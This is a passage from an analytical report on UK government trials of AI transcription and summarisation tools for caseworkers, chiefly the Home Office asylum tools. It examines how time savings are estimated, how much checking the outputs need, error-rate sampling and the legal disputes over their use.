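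Nobody knows which group is checking the right amount. The social workers caught serious errors, including gibberish in place of names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. Someone who was in the room would probably notice either quickly. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot, and even a longer check of one record might not reveal it.

Councils have produced figures that are more precise but harder to interpret. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an evaluation by two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, who studied feedback and usage from 91 staff in three English councils in 2024 and interviewed 11 of the staff. Several interviewees felt they spent much less time writing up notes. The largest reduction came from one of the councils, Swindon, whose data showed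 the average conversation for a Care Act assessment, which establishes what support an adult needs, falling from 90 minutes to 35.

That figure covers only the conversation, not any checking of the notes afterwards. It is also unclear whether the change is an improvement. A social worker who no longer stops to write can ask the same questions in less time, but a person who gets 35 minutes instead of 90 has less opportunity to mention something nobody asked about.

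The government's AI team, i.AI, tested its transcription tool, Minute, with more than 400 users in 22 councils. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* repeats i.AI's results. Some users reported that Minute halved their note-taking time, and one council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%. Both figures are estimates collected by the developer, and neither is said to account for the time spent checking Minute's output.

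The association's account is more useful on overhead. Minute costs less than £3 per user per month to run, but councils also spent staff time on it. Each could nominate up to three people to coordinate a six-week trial for about 25 users. Wokingham's staff also made video tutorials and ran weekly drop-in sessions. Data protection and other approvals took more than a month in 41% of councils.

If three coordinators each spent 40 hours on such a trial, and each of the 25 users recorded 20 meetings, the coordinators' time would add about 14 minutes per meeting, which could cancel the saving. If the same work supported ten times as many meetings, it would add less than a minute and a half to each. A short pilot can therefore overstate the overhead per meeting in longer use, but an agency that leaves overhead out altogether will overestimate the time the tool saves.

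### Ten assumed minutes in probation

Probation staff in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe to record and summarise their meetings with offenders. It has the largest published total of hours saved, although nobody measured those hours. In February, the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) put the total at 25,000 hours. The ministry multiplied the 150,000 summarised meetings that software had logged by ten minutes each, a figure that a team in the prison and probation service offered as "a broad operational assumption".

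By late July, the Ministry of Justice had counted 1.2 million meetings and raised its indicative total to 200,000 hours. It calls the figure illustrative and warns that it does not account for the length of meetings, how staff use the tool or the quality of the summaries. The ministry does not say whether the ten minutes saved per meeting allow for checking. If they do not, and staff spend five minutes checking each summary, the saving falls to 100,000 hours, and if they spend ten, it falls to zero. The published total would be the same in each case because it depends only on the number of meetings.

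The 25,000-hour figure has sometimes been quoted without its warnings. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* quotes David Lammy, the justice secretary, describing the hours as time the trials had saved. The Ministry of Justice also announced that the tool could free up 18,750 calendar days a year. That is 450,000 hours divided by 24, and the 450,000 hours is a forecast the ministry had modelled from assumptions about adoption, the number of meetings and the time saved in each.

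Users rate the tool highly, with an average of 4.7 out of 5 across more than 63,000 ratings left in the software by June. The ratings were voluntary, and they measure satisfaction. Users could be satisfied with a tool that made their work less tiring even if it saved no time.

### Copilot in government offices

Several UK public bodies have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. Most users in these trials were not caseworkers, but they used Copilot for tasks that caseworkers also do, such as summarising documents and writing emails.

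The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial in central government, which gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, including the Home Office. Two departments published their own detailed evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports that HMRC, the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) reports that the health service's figure is also based on participants' own estimates.

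| Trial | Reported saving | How obtained | Was checking counted? | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 government organisations | 26 minutes a day | Users' estimates, no comparison group | Left to respondents | Government Digital Service |
| Department for Business and Trade, diaries | 1.3 hours per written draft, less or nothing for other tasks | 300 users' diaries | Only if users included it in task time | The department |
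| Same department, observed tasks | 29 minutes on summaries, a loss of 4 on Excel analysis | Researchers timed 11 people | Only checks made during the session | The department |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 19 minutes a day | Survey of users and non-users | Left to respondents | The department |
| HMRC | About 60 minutes a week | Users' reports, adjusted for uneven use and response bias | Left to respondents | HMRC |
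| NHS | 43 minutes a day | Participants' estimates | Left to respondents | Accenture, for the health service |

The NHS figure is the weakest. *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”*, a post on the trade blog Office Watch, reports that a freedom of information request traced the figure to 86 case studies nominated by the participating organisations. The underlying report was written by Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot rollouts. Elsewhere, the report gives a saving of four hours a month, or about 12 minutes a working day, which matches HMRC's figure of 60 minutes a week.

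The Department for Business and Trade made the most careful attempt to subtract time spent on new work from the time saved. For one week, licence holders recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they hadn't used the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and on summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8. Image generation went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

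Multiplying the adjusted savings by the number of tasks gives roughly two hours a week for each person who returned a diary, or about 25 minutes a day. But only 32% of licence holders returned one. If the rest saved nothing, the average across all licence holders falls to about eight minutes a day. The true average is probably between these figures, since some of those who didn't respond may have been satisfied users who had no time to fill in a diary.

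The department also watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Excel data analysis | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
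| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |

With two or three people in each group, one slow worker could explain any of these differences. Still, the Excel result does not fit well with the diaries, in which users believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. Speed also means little without a measure of accuracy. Copilot users finished the slides almost eight minutes sooner, but someone would then have had to correct their work.

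The Department for Work and Pensions compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users, but it gave no licences to frontline staff such as those in jobcentres. Its estimate of 19 minutes saved is adjusted for interest in AI. Before that adjustment, the estimate was 10 to 12 minutes. The researchers had planned the adjustment in advance, and argue that keen staff spend longer on such tasks anyway. However, they asked about earlier interest after people had used Copilot, when a good experience could have influenced the answers. A range of 10 to 19 minutes represents the result better than either end.

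It is also unclear whether 19 minutes is a daily total. The department averaged its measure over eight tasks, with estimates ranging from 9 to 26 minutes and a mean of 19. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, yet only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour. A few users told interviewers that checking had cancelled out the time saved. One had to go back and check whether search results were relevant, and felt that doing the job manually "would have been better".

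### Why reported savings tend to be too high

To report a saving, people have to estimate how long a task would have taken without the tool, though they never did it that way. Some of the diary-keepers at the business department also entered minutes in a field meant for hours. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) summarises a review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found that some studies don't let respondents report that a task took longer. This omission alone can produce an apparent saving. If half of all tasks take ten minutes less with a tool and half take ten minutes more, the true average saving is zero, but a form whose lowest answer is "no time saved" will show an average saving of five minutes.

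Relying on volunteers makes the problem worse. At the business department, volunteers held about 70% of the licences but returned 82% of the diaries. At the work and pensions department, users had been far more interested in Copilot from the start than the comparison group. Enthusiasts may learn faster, choose more suitable tasks and judge the results more kindly, so their savings poorly predict what colleagues who are told to use the tool would save. HMRC's random allocation deals with this better than a survey of volunteers, although its staff still estimated their own time.

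Saving time on a task may not increase output, even if the saving is measured accurately. Cutting 25 minutes from a 70-minute task saves 36% of the time on that task, but only 4% of the time on a ten-hour case. The saving may also not help the person waiting for a decision. An unemployment adjudicator who writes questions faster, for example, still has to wait for the replies. At the work and pensions department, 89% of users who saved time spent it on other tasks, which may have been valuable but were not counted. The business department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Some of its staff used the time for training or a lunchtime walk.

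Time saved in one office can create work in another. According to the foreword to McClory-Tiarks (2026), an academic paper on AI in probation, a tool can affect linked tasks and processes. A supervisor may have to read AI-drafted assessments more closely, and a tribunal may have to sort out a refusal based on a wrong date. The caseworker's estimate of minutes saved doesn't include this extra work.

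In the asylum example, suppose 5% of summaries contain an error that the official wouldn't have made by hand, and that re-reading the transcript always finds it. An official who re-reads half the transcripts saves 25 minutes a case and leaves errors in 2.5% of cases. That saving disappears if other staff later spend an average of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, on each remaining error. Many errors will have no consequences, but one contested appeal could take more than 17 hours.

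Learning can bias a trial in either direction. New users waste time on poor instructions to the tool, and most of the work and pensions department's users taught themselves by trial and error, so an early measurement may understate the time they will eventually save. But caseworkers who get used to a tool may also check it less. If the official in the example re-reads 40% of transcripts instead of 80%, the net saving rises from 7 minutes to 31, although the tool is no better. To a manager tracking only time saved, less checking looks the same as successful adoption. An agency can tell them apart only if it records the share of outputs that staff check, as well as the time they take.

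Most of these flaws push the figure upwards, so the lower estimates deserve more weight. Time logs would help, but few trials have them. The trial of SNAP caseworkers in Los Angeles had them, and it found no significant difference in time between caseworkers with and without a chatbot.

### Where a gain survives checking

Checking doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. People can often correct a draft faster than they could write one, particularly when they attended the meeting it describes. Business department staff reported spending less time on quality assurance with Copilot for 51% of the emails they wrote and 48% of the meetings they transcribed or summarised. Some may have checked less carefully, since users admitted to not reviewing every output thoroughly. But careless checking can't explain why the people who summarised reports with Copilot in the timed sessions were both faster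 and more accurate.

In *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) watched 24 practitioners at a family service agency in Southeast Asia try a drafting tool on their own anonymised cases. Its drafts of structured case reports were largely usable, and several practitioners would have pasted them in directly. When the tool misread a nickname, the worker spotted the mistake and willingly corrected it. These workers knew the clients, so they could check a report without going back through the file. The researchers did not time the practitioners. Practitioners worried that less experienced colleagues would not recognise poor output.

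The tool's drafts should also be compared with the records that caseworkers actually produce. Parker accepts that a transcription tool, used responsibly, may produce a record at least as good as an overstretched social worker's notes. Someone who writes up three visits from memory at the end of the day also leaves things out, and has no recording to check the notes against. If the tool's draft is more complete, an agency could reasonably use the tool even if checking takes up all the time saved.

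Spending less time on paperwork and more with people is a benefit even if caseworkers complete no more cases. Social workers spend only about 20% of their week in direct contact with the people they support, according to Parker. That is 7.4 hours in a 37-hour week, so one extra hour would increase contact time by 14%. A probation officer quoted by Computer Weekly felt able, for once, "to look at the person in front of me". Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* reports that users of a form-filling assistant in Riverside County, California, described a similar change. The tool flags every field it has filled and explains where the data came from, which should make checking quicker. The pilot had only about a dozen users, and the praise came from a webinar the developer hosted.

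Agencies can measure this benefit by logging contact hours before and after they introduce a tool, whereas a count of completed cases would miss it. They would also have to let caseworkers keep the time saved. Most of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study could decide how to use that time, but some managers implied that caseloads might rise. Extra cases would take up the hours that social workers had hoped to spend with clients and that they also need for checking the tool's output.

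## The UK asylum tools from pilot to full use

The UK Home Office piloted two generative AI tools for asylum officials in 2024 and has since given them to every official who decides claims. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) uses a language model to write a short summary of an asylum interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries.

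Ministers cite the time officials saved in the pilots, and also tell Parliament that officials must still read all the evidence. Both statements can be true, depending on how officials use the summaries, but the pilots did not record how officials used them.

### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes separate pilots of the two tools. Each took place in two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available.

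| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |
| Reported saving per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

ACS cut the time officials spent reviewing interview transcripts by 32% relative to the comparison group, so the average must have been roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. APS saved officials about 12 minutes of research before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The Home Office does not say how long that research took without the tool.

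The government estimates that the two tools together save around an hour a case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). That figure is the sum of 23 and 37 minutes, which come from different offices. The sum is plausible because the tools do different jobs, but the pilots did not test them together.

The averages in the ACS pilot come from only about three cases per official, logged in an eight-week phase, both with and without the tool. If one of the 15 comparison officials had taken twice as long as the others, the group's average would have risen by about five minutes. The Home Office gives no margin of error and doesn't describe how it assigned officials to the groups, but it warns that the findings depend on self-reporting.

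The survey results look more solid as percentages than as people.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| ACS helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 of 26 |
| Would keep using ACS | 65% | 17 of 26 |
| ACS gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 of 26 |
| Not fully confident in ACS summaries | 23% | 6 of 26 |
| Confident that APS represented the policy notes accurately | 79% | 31 of 39 |
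| Would keep using APS | 54% | 21 of 39 |
| Not confident in the accuracy of APS | 5% | 2 of 39 |

Campaigners cite the 23% figure against ACS, and the minister then responsible for asylum repeated it in April 2026 when an MP asked about error rates. It represents six of the 26 officials who replied in the first phase, and another 34 did not reply. Even if those who replied were typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 42%. After the second phase, only six of 45 users replied, and the evaluators excluded their answers.

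The Home Office also concluded that neither tool affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers had scored a sample from each group and found similar proportions satisfactory, but the published account doesn't give the sample sizes. Even if reviewers had scored all 429 cases logged in the ACS pilot, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points either way. The pilot could therefore have ruled out a very large fall in quality, but not a moderate one.

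The evidence on overreliance is even weaker. Evaluators interviewed 11 ACS users, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but a user who had missed a fact because the summary left it out would have given the same answer.

### Specialists vetted the summaries first

A technical specialist reviewed each summary for accuracy before any official in the pilot saw it. The specialists removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had information missing, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. If the 334 logged cases are the ones whose summaries passed this check, the specialists removed about 33 out of 367.

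The reported saving of 23 minutes a case leaves out the time specialists spent vetting the summaries. If vetting took ten minutes a summary, the real saving was 13 minutes a case, and if it took 30, the tool added seven minutes. Once the time spent on rejected summaries is included, the tool saves time only if vetting takes less than about 21 minutes a summary. The Home Office has not published how long vetting took. It probably took more than a few minutes, because a specialist can find missing information only by reading the transcript, and officials without the tool took 72 minutes to review one.

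Removing the failed summaries may also have made the tool look faster. If the model did worst on long, confused interviews, and the removed 9% would have taken 120 minutes each to review, the cases left in the test group would have averaged about 67 minutes even without a summary. The comparison group kept its difficult cases, so nearly five of the 23 minutes would have come from removing those cases from the test group. Nobody can tell whether this happened without knowing which cases the specialists removed.

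Pilot users saw only the faults that specialists had missed, so they formed their trust in ACS on better summaries than their colleagues now get. An official who reads three unvetted summaries with a 9% fault rate has about a one in four chance of seeing at least one faulty summary. The pilot users' confidence may have matched the quality of the filtered summaries, but it is weak evidence of how far anyone should trust unfiltered ones.

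The specialists may have missed many faulty summaries. Senior caseworkers checked technical specialists' work between April 2024 and March 2025, which includes the pilot period, and only 28% of their checks on decisions produced a satisfactory score, according to the borders inspectorate. These checks covered the specialists' ordinary assessments, not ACS, but they give little reason to treat 9% as the full error rate. If specialists caught 70% of the faulty summaries, for example, about 13% of all summaries would have been faulty, and about 4% of those that reached officials would still have had errors.

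Officials could not easily check the summaries themselves, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact appeared. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice. Some users, presumably those who tried to trace the statements, reported that they saved very little time for this reason.

### Reading everything and still saving 23 minutes

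In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, stated that officials are "required to read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant". The interview transcript is usually the central piece of that evidence. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) argues that, given this duty, the summary saves the 23 minutes only to the extent that officials read it instead of the transcript.

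Officials can meet the duty to read the transcript and still save time if the ACS summary replaces only later readings. They may interview someone in March, return to the file in May, and then search the transcript again while writing the decision. The Home Office describes the purpose of ACS as faster familiarisation or "(re)familiarisation" with a case, and users said the summary worked as a refresher.

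If a two-hour interview through an interpreter produces 9,000 words, reading them all once at 250 words a minute takes 36 minutes. The pilot's 49 minutes could then have at least two explanations.

| Activity | No summary | Summary used as a refresher | Summary used in place of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading of the transcript | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Reading the summary | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Going back over the transcript | 36 | 8 | 26 |
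| Total minutes | 72 | 49 | 49 |

In the middle column the official reads every word, and in the last column only half of them on the first pass, but the time logs would be identical. The innocent explanation is therefore possible, but only if officials without the tool spent about half their transcript time rereading and the summary removed most of that.

The claim also becomes harder to believe as transcripts get longer. The Home Office reports that they can run to 50 pages or more. At the two minutes a page assumed in earlier examples, a caseworker could read only 22 pages in the 44 minutes left after reading the summary. The department could test the claim by comparing the time logged in its pilot records with the length of each transcript.

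A summary can remind officials of an interview they conducted, but those who inherit the file have no memory of the interview. In a survey by the borders inspectorate, 184 of 252 officials said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. If an official who inherits the file saves 23 minutes, the time most likely comes from their first reading. The pilot did not report savings separately for the two groups.

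The department's routine quality checks also can't show how many pages of a transcript an official read. Norris told Parliament that reviewers ask whether the official considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. But a decision can mention a transcript even if the official read only part of it.

### Rollout

The Home Office had given APS to all its asylum decision-making units by July 2025. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) refers to a planned start for ACS in January 2026, but the tool went live on 27 April. Norris gave Parliament conflicting answers about this on 28 April, saying in one that ACS had become operational the day before and in another that it had "not yet been operationalised".

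The pilot evaluators had recommended that the department fix the known limitations before a full rollout, monitor the tools continuously in the early stages, and evaluate them fully afterwards. For APS, the Home Office trained caseworkers before launch, required all staff to take a general AI course and opened an inbox for reporting faults. Norris confirmed in April 2026 that it had not written a standard operating procedure. The software logs every question that officials ask, so the answers can be audited.

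At that time specialists were still testing the answers with the department's country information team. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* cites Anna Turley, Norris's successor as minister, as saying that the testing had stopped by August. APS has been in use for longer than ACS but now has less quality control.

APS is the safer tool in one respect, because an official can usually open the source. Users in the pilot said it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, and the Home Office designed it on the assumption that officials would go on to the full policy note. But those notes summarise reports from elsewhere, so an official who opens one still can't see what its writers left out. Open Rights Group described the output of APS as "summaries of summaries" in January 2026. In a briefing for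 parliamentarians, Alsherif and Deen (2026) say the independent group that advises on country information should consider how AI summarises it.

### What the borders inspector found

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, John Tuckett, examined the quality of asylum decisions between June and December 2025. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), published in June 2026, describes the offices where the Home Office was introducing the tools. It does not evaluate ACS, which was not yet in general use.

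The inspectorate surveyed officials in July and August 2025, just after the APS rollout. Its tables cover 252 of them.

| Had used for interviews or decisions | Officials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 142 | 56% |
| APS | 95 | 38% |
| ACS | 6 | 2% |
| Other AI tools | 38 | 15% |

Of the 138 officials who gave a view on accuracy, 72 agreed that the AI tools they had used provided accurate and relevant information, and 21 disagreed. Only 55 of 137 agreed that the tools had made them more productive, while 38 disagreed. These answers cover every kind of AI tool, not just APS, and some must have come from people who had used none, since only 110 officials reported using any. Still, if APS were clearly saving its users 37 minutes a case, more of them might have been expected to report being more productive, although some had been using it for only a few weeks.

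Tuckett called the effectiveness and reliability of APS "varied". Managers blamed low awareness of the tool on a clash with the rollout of Microsoft's Copilot, which officials are not allowed to use for asylum interviews or decisions. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with those instances. The 38 officials who had used "other AI tools" may include people who did this, but the published table does not name the tools.

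Any estimate of reliance has to account for unapproved use. The department can audit the questions officials put to APS, but it has no comparable record of what they paste into chatbots. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused the claim of a Moroccan woman and her child. The official who signed the refusal had apparently not opened the document. Bot Mutiny notes that WIRED did not say whether ACS or APS was involved, so the case can't count as evidence against either.

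The working conditions that Tuckett describes leave little room for checking. When asked what senior managers prioritise, 211 of the 252 officials said the quantity of their output, five said the quality, and 27 said both. The department raised productivity targets in July 2025, the same month it completed the APS rollout. There is no evidence that it did so because of the tool, but an official who saves 37 minutes and has to meet a higher target cannot spend all of that time on checking.

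Staff turnover makes the problem worse. In the year to May 2025, 42% of decision-makers left, typically after about 11 months in the role. Many of those who received ACS in April 2026 would therefore have joined after the 2024 pilots and had little experience of working without AI.

The inspection also gives an idea of the quality of officials' decisions before ACS. Inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Both are well below the 75% target. In most of the worst-scoring 6% of decisions, reviewers judged that the outcome itself was probably wrong. Case files showed poor recording and assessment of relevant facts, so an accurate summary might well have improved some of these decisions. But because two analyses of the same scores differ by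 eight points, the department would struggle to detect a change of three or four points caused by a tool.

### The two stages of sampling

The first figures on the accuracy of ACS in live use emerged in autumn 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October, draws on answers to 11 parliamentary questions, six replies to freedom of information requests and two ministerial letters, from Norris on 22 June and Turley on 7 August. Illingworth says the counts of failed summaries come from the freedom of information replies. In the letters, Norris pointed to the monthly check on whether officials read all the evidence, and Turley confirmed that this check does not cover the summary. Turley also wrote that the department does not specifically tell applicants that it has used AI on their claims.

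Home Office specialists checked 203 ACS summaries between April and July. Any summary that failed or raised a concern went to a second review.

| Stage | Reviewed | Failed | Passed or not failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 203 | 45 (22%) | 139 passed, 19 neither passed nor failed |
| Second review | 56 | 30 (54%) | 26 |

The second reviewers saw only summaries that were already under suspicion, so the 54% is not an error rate for ACS. The 30 failures are 15% of the original sample. Adding this 15% to the 22% would count most or all of those 30 failures twice.

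Which figure is the better estimate depends on how far one trusts the second reviewers. Of the 64 summaries that did not pass the first review, 56 had a second, so at least 37 of the 45 failures were reviewed twice. Only 30 summaries failed the second review, so at least seven failed the first but not the second. Specialists evidently disagree about what counts as a failure. A second review can also clear a summary that the first reviewer failed, but nobody rechecks the 139 that passed, so summaries with faults the first reviewer missed still count as passes.

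Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for factual consistency. The form has three other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A low relevance score does not by itself fail a summary. If a summary omits a period of detention, a reviewer might judge it useless for that reason, but it can pass if it reads well and contains no false statements.

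In the pilot, by contrast, missing information was a reason for removal. The live test is more lenient on omissions and may be stricter on usefulness, so its figures are hard to compare with the pilot's 9%. Open Rights Group makes that comparison when it calls the new figures "significantly higher". The Home Office has not published how it chose the 203 summaries. If specialists picked ones that looked doubtful, the failure rate overstates the rate for ACS as a whole. If they chose at random, the 22% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and even the 15% would be hard to reconcile with the tool having improved since the pilot.

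Open Rights Group emphasises that the sample covers just 0.3% of the summaries, but the precision of an error rate depends on the size of a random sample and hardly at all on its share of the total. A random 203 out of 70,000 would be about as informative as a random 203 out of 7,000. The 0.3% is also an estimate, based on the Home Office's average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months. The number of summaries is not public, and ACS was live for little more than three of those months.

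In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before it reached an official. In live use, specialists check only a handful, and more than 99% of summaries reach officials without a specialist's review if the estimate is anywhere near right. This keeps running costs low, because even if each of the 203 checks took an hour, they would add an average of only about ten seconds per case across 70,000 cases. Officials now have to find the faults themselves, with higher targets and, at least in the pilot version, no references to the transcript. At a failure rate of 15%, an official who reads ten summaries has an 80% chance of receiving at least one that the specialists would fail.

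Nobody knows how many of these faults officials catch. In four months, the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven messages. If ACS had produced only 10,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, officials would have had 1,500 to report. They may have noticed many of them and worked from the transcript instead, since reporting a fault doesn't count towards a target. Illingworth sensibly treats the seven reports as evidence of how officials use the inbox, not of how many summaries are faulty.

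### Fewer decisions and longer waits

Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. By its analysis, the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. If the tools save an hour a case, one might expect more decisions and shorter waits.

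These figures provide almost no evidence about the tools. The Home Office decides fewer claims when it has fewer to decide. The total awaiting a decision fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025, and the number of people waiting then halved over the year to June 2026. The Home Office's *More asylum hotels closed as reforms ease pressure on communities*, from November 2026, also reports a 21% fall in new claims. As a backlog shrinks, the remaining cases tend to be older and harder. When officials decide those cases, the average wait goes up even if each one takes less work than before.

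The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the tools lengthened waits. ACS went live at the end of April, so it can't explain a slow April, and by July 2025 officials in the comparison period already had APS. The increase is also too large to plausibly come from time spent reading or correcting summaries. If the average wait had been 100 days, a 29% increase would add 29 days. High turnover, new targets and a reorganisation of the department's asylum work in late 2025 all happened over the same period.

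The Home Office's own trend figures are no better as evidence. The November announcement claims a fourfold increase in asylum decision-making, but the department does not attribute the increase to AI. The increase is compatible with a 42% fall only because the two comparisons start from different dates.

To isolate the effect of the tools, the Home Office would need to compare similar cases handled with and without them over the same period. It could have introduced ACS in its 15 main decision-making units in a random order. Now that everyone has access, it could withhold the ACS summary in a random half of cases and switch off APS in another, independently chosen random half. Each official would then handle cases with both tools, only ACS, only APS, and neither, so differences in speed between officials would largely cancel out.

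Such a trial could measure changes in review time quickly. If review times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, about 50 cases in each group would usually be enough to detect a saving of 23 minutes, though differences in how individual officials work would raise that number somewhat. Measuring quality would take much longer, because detecting a fall in the share of satisfactory decisions from 54% to 49% needs about 1,560 scored decisions in each group.

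The department's reviewers scored 3,040 decisions in their routine sampling in the year to October 2025. If the department randomly withheld summaries from some cases, a year of this sampling would come close to answering the question about ACS, at almost no extra cost. Reviewers would have to score decisions against the transcript without seeing the summary, and the department would first have to resolve the discrepancies in its quality data.

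### The legal challenge and the promised reviews

In their March 2026 legal opinion for Open Rights Group, barristers at Cloisters chambers also argue that applicants have a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to receive the summaries. They consider this strongest for ACS, which summarises the applicant's own testimony. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* adds that the department may breach data protection law if it denies people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data.

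The Home Office regards ACS and APS as aids. A spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. On this view, a summary is more like an official's private notes than evidence, so applicants don't need to see it. The transcript remains the record, and applicants can correct it.

This is a reasonable defence if officials read the transcript. If some of them rely on the summary for facts they have not read elsewhere, the summary has become part of the basis for the decision, and the applicant has had no opportunity to correct it. The legal dispute, like the dispute over time, therefore depends largely on what officials read in practice. The Home Office has not published this information, only its requirements for what they must read.

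In June 2026 the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the Home Office's refusal to release information about its evaluation of the pilots, partly to protect policy-making. The ICO is now investigating a separate refusal to disclose how staff use the tools and what training they received. Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office told campaigners that it was completing its records for the register retrospectively, and that it had no plans for an independent audit because the tools were still at an early stage.

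Two further reviews are possible. The Home Office says it monitors the tools regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout, but by late October it had given no date. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it draws up its topics for 2027. It will not confirm whether the tools are among them until it publishes its priorities.

Either review may have to deal with a change of model. Open Rights Group says both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, while WIRED reports that they run on the older GPT-4. No published government document names the model. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If WIRED is right, the Home Office will have to move both tools to another model within weeks, and the failure rates from the 203 summaries will no longer apply.

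## Designs and procedures that change how caseworkers check

The Home Office's pilot summaries had no links to the transcript, and its officials have little time to check. An agency can change both of these conditions and several others. Some changes make each check longer, while others help a caseworker find more errors in the same time. Researchers have tested most of these changes on volunteers in online experiments and few on people who decide real cases.

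### Links to the source passage

When a statement links to its source, the caseworker doesn't have to search for it. In the earlier example of an interview summary with 12 statements, links cut the tracing time from 12 minutes to four. If 5% of summaries contain an error and tracing finds half of those errors, tracing with links is worthwhile when an uncaught error would lose more than 160 minutes, compared with 480 without links. Caseworkers are therefore likely to check more summaries and catch more invented or altered facts.

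Nava's *Refining an AI chatbot that cites its sources* reports that benefits staff wanted to see the exact text behind an answer, not a link to a long document. In one example, a staff member asked about the Earned Income Tax Credit. The answer was about that credit, but the quotation below it was about the Child Tax Credit. A caseworker who reads the quotation can spot this mismatch without knowing the rules for either credit.

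Nava needed three attempts to make the quotations usable. The software that matched questions to documents could read only about 500 words at a time, so the developers cut the documents into pieces of that length and showed staff the same pieces, some of which started in the middle of a paragraph. One piece takes two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and a staff member told Nava that they could put callers on hold for only two minutes at a time. Cutting the documents into paragraphs instead made the quotations easier to read but the answers worse, because the language model had less context. The third version gives the model longer sections and has it choose the most relevant paragraphs to display.

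The third version is easier to use, but the model chooses which part of the source the caseworker sees. It may overlook an exception in the next paragraph and leave that paragraph out of the display. The caseworker then sees a genuine quotation that appears to support a wrong answer. A button that opens the whole section would help, though reading it takes time. Nava gives no figures for how long staff took to check answers or how many errors they caught.

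Links can't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no statement to link from. Software could shade every part of the transcript that the summary cites, so that the official only has to read the rest, but this would save little time. If each of the 12 statements cites half a page of a 50-page transcript, 44 pages remain unshaded, and reading them takes 88 minutes, compared with 100 for the whole transcript.

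### Confidence scores and explanations

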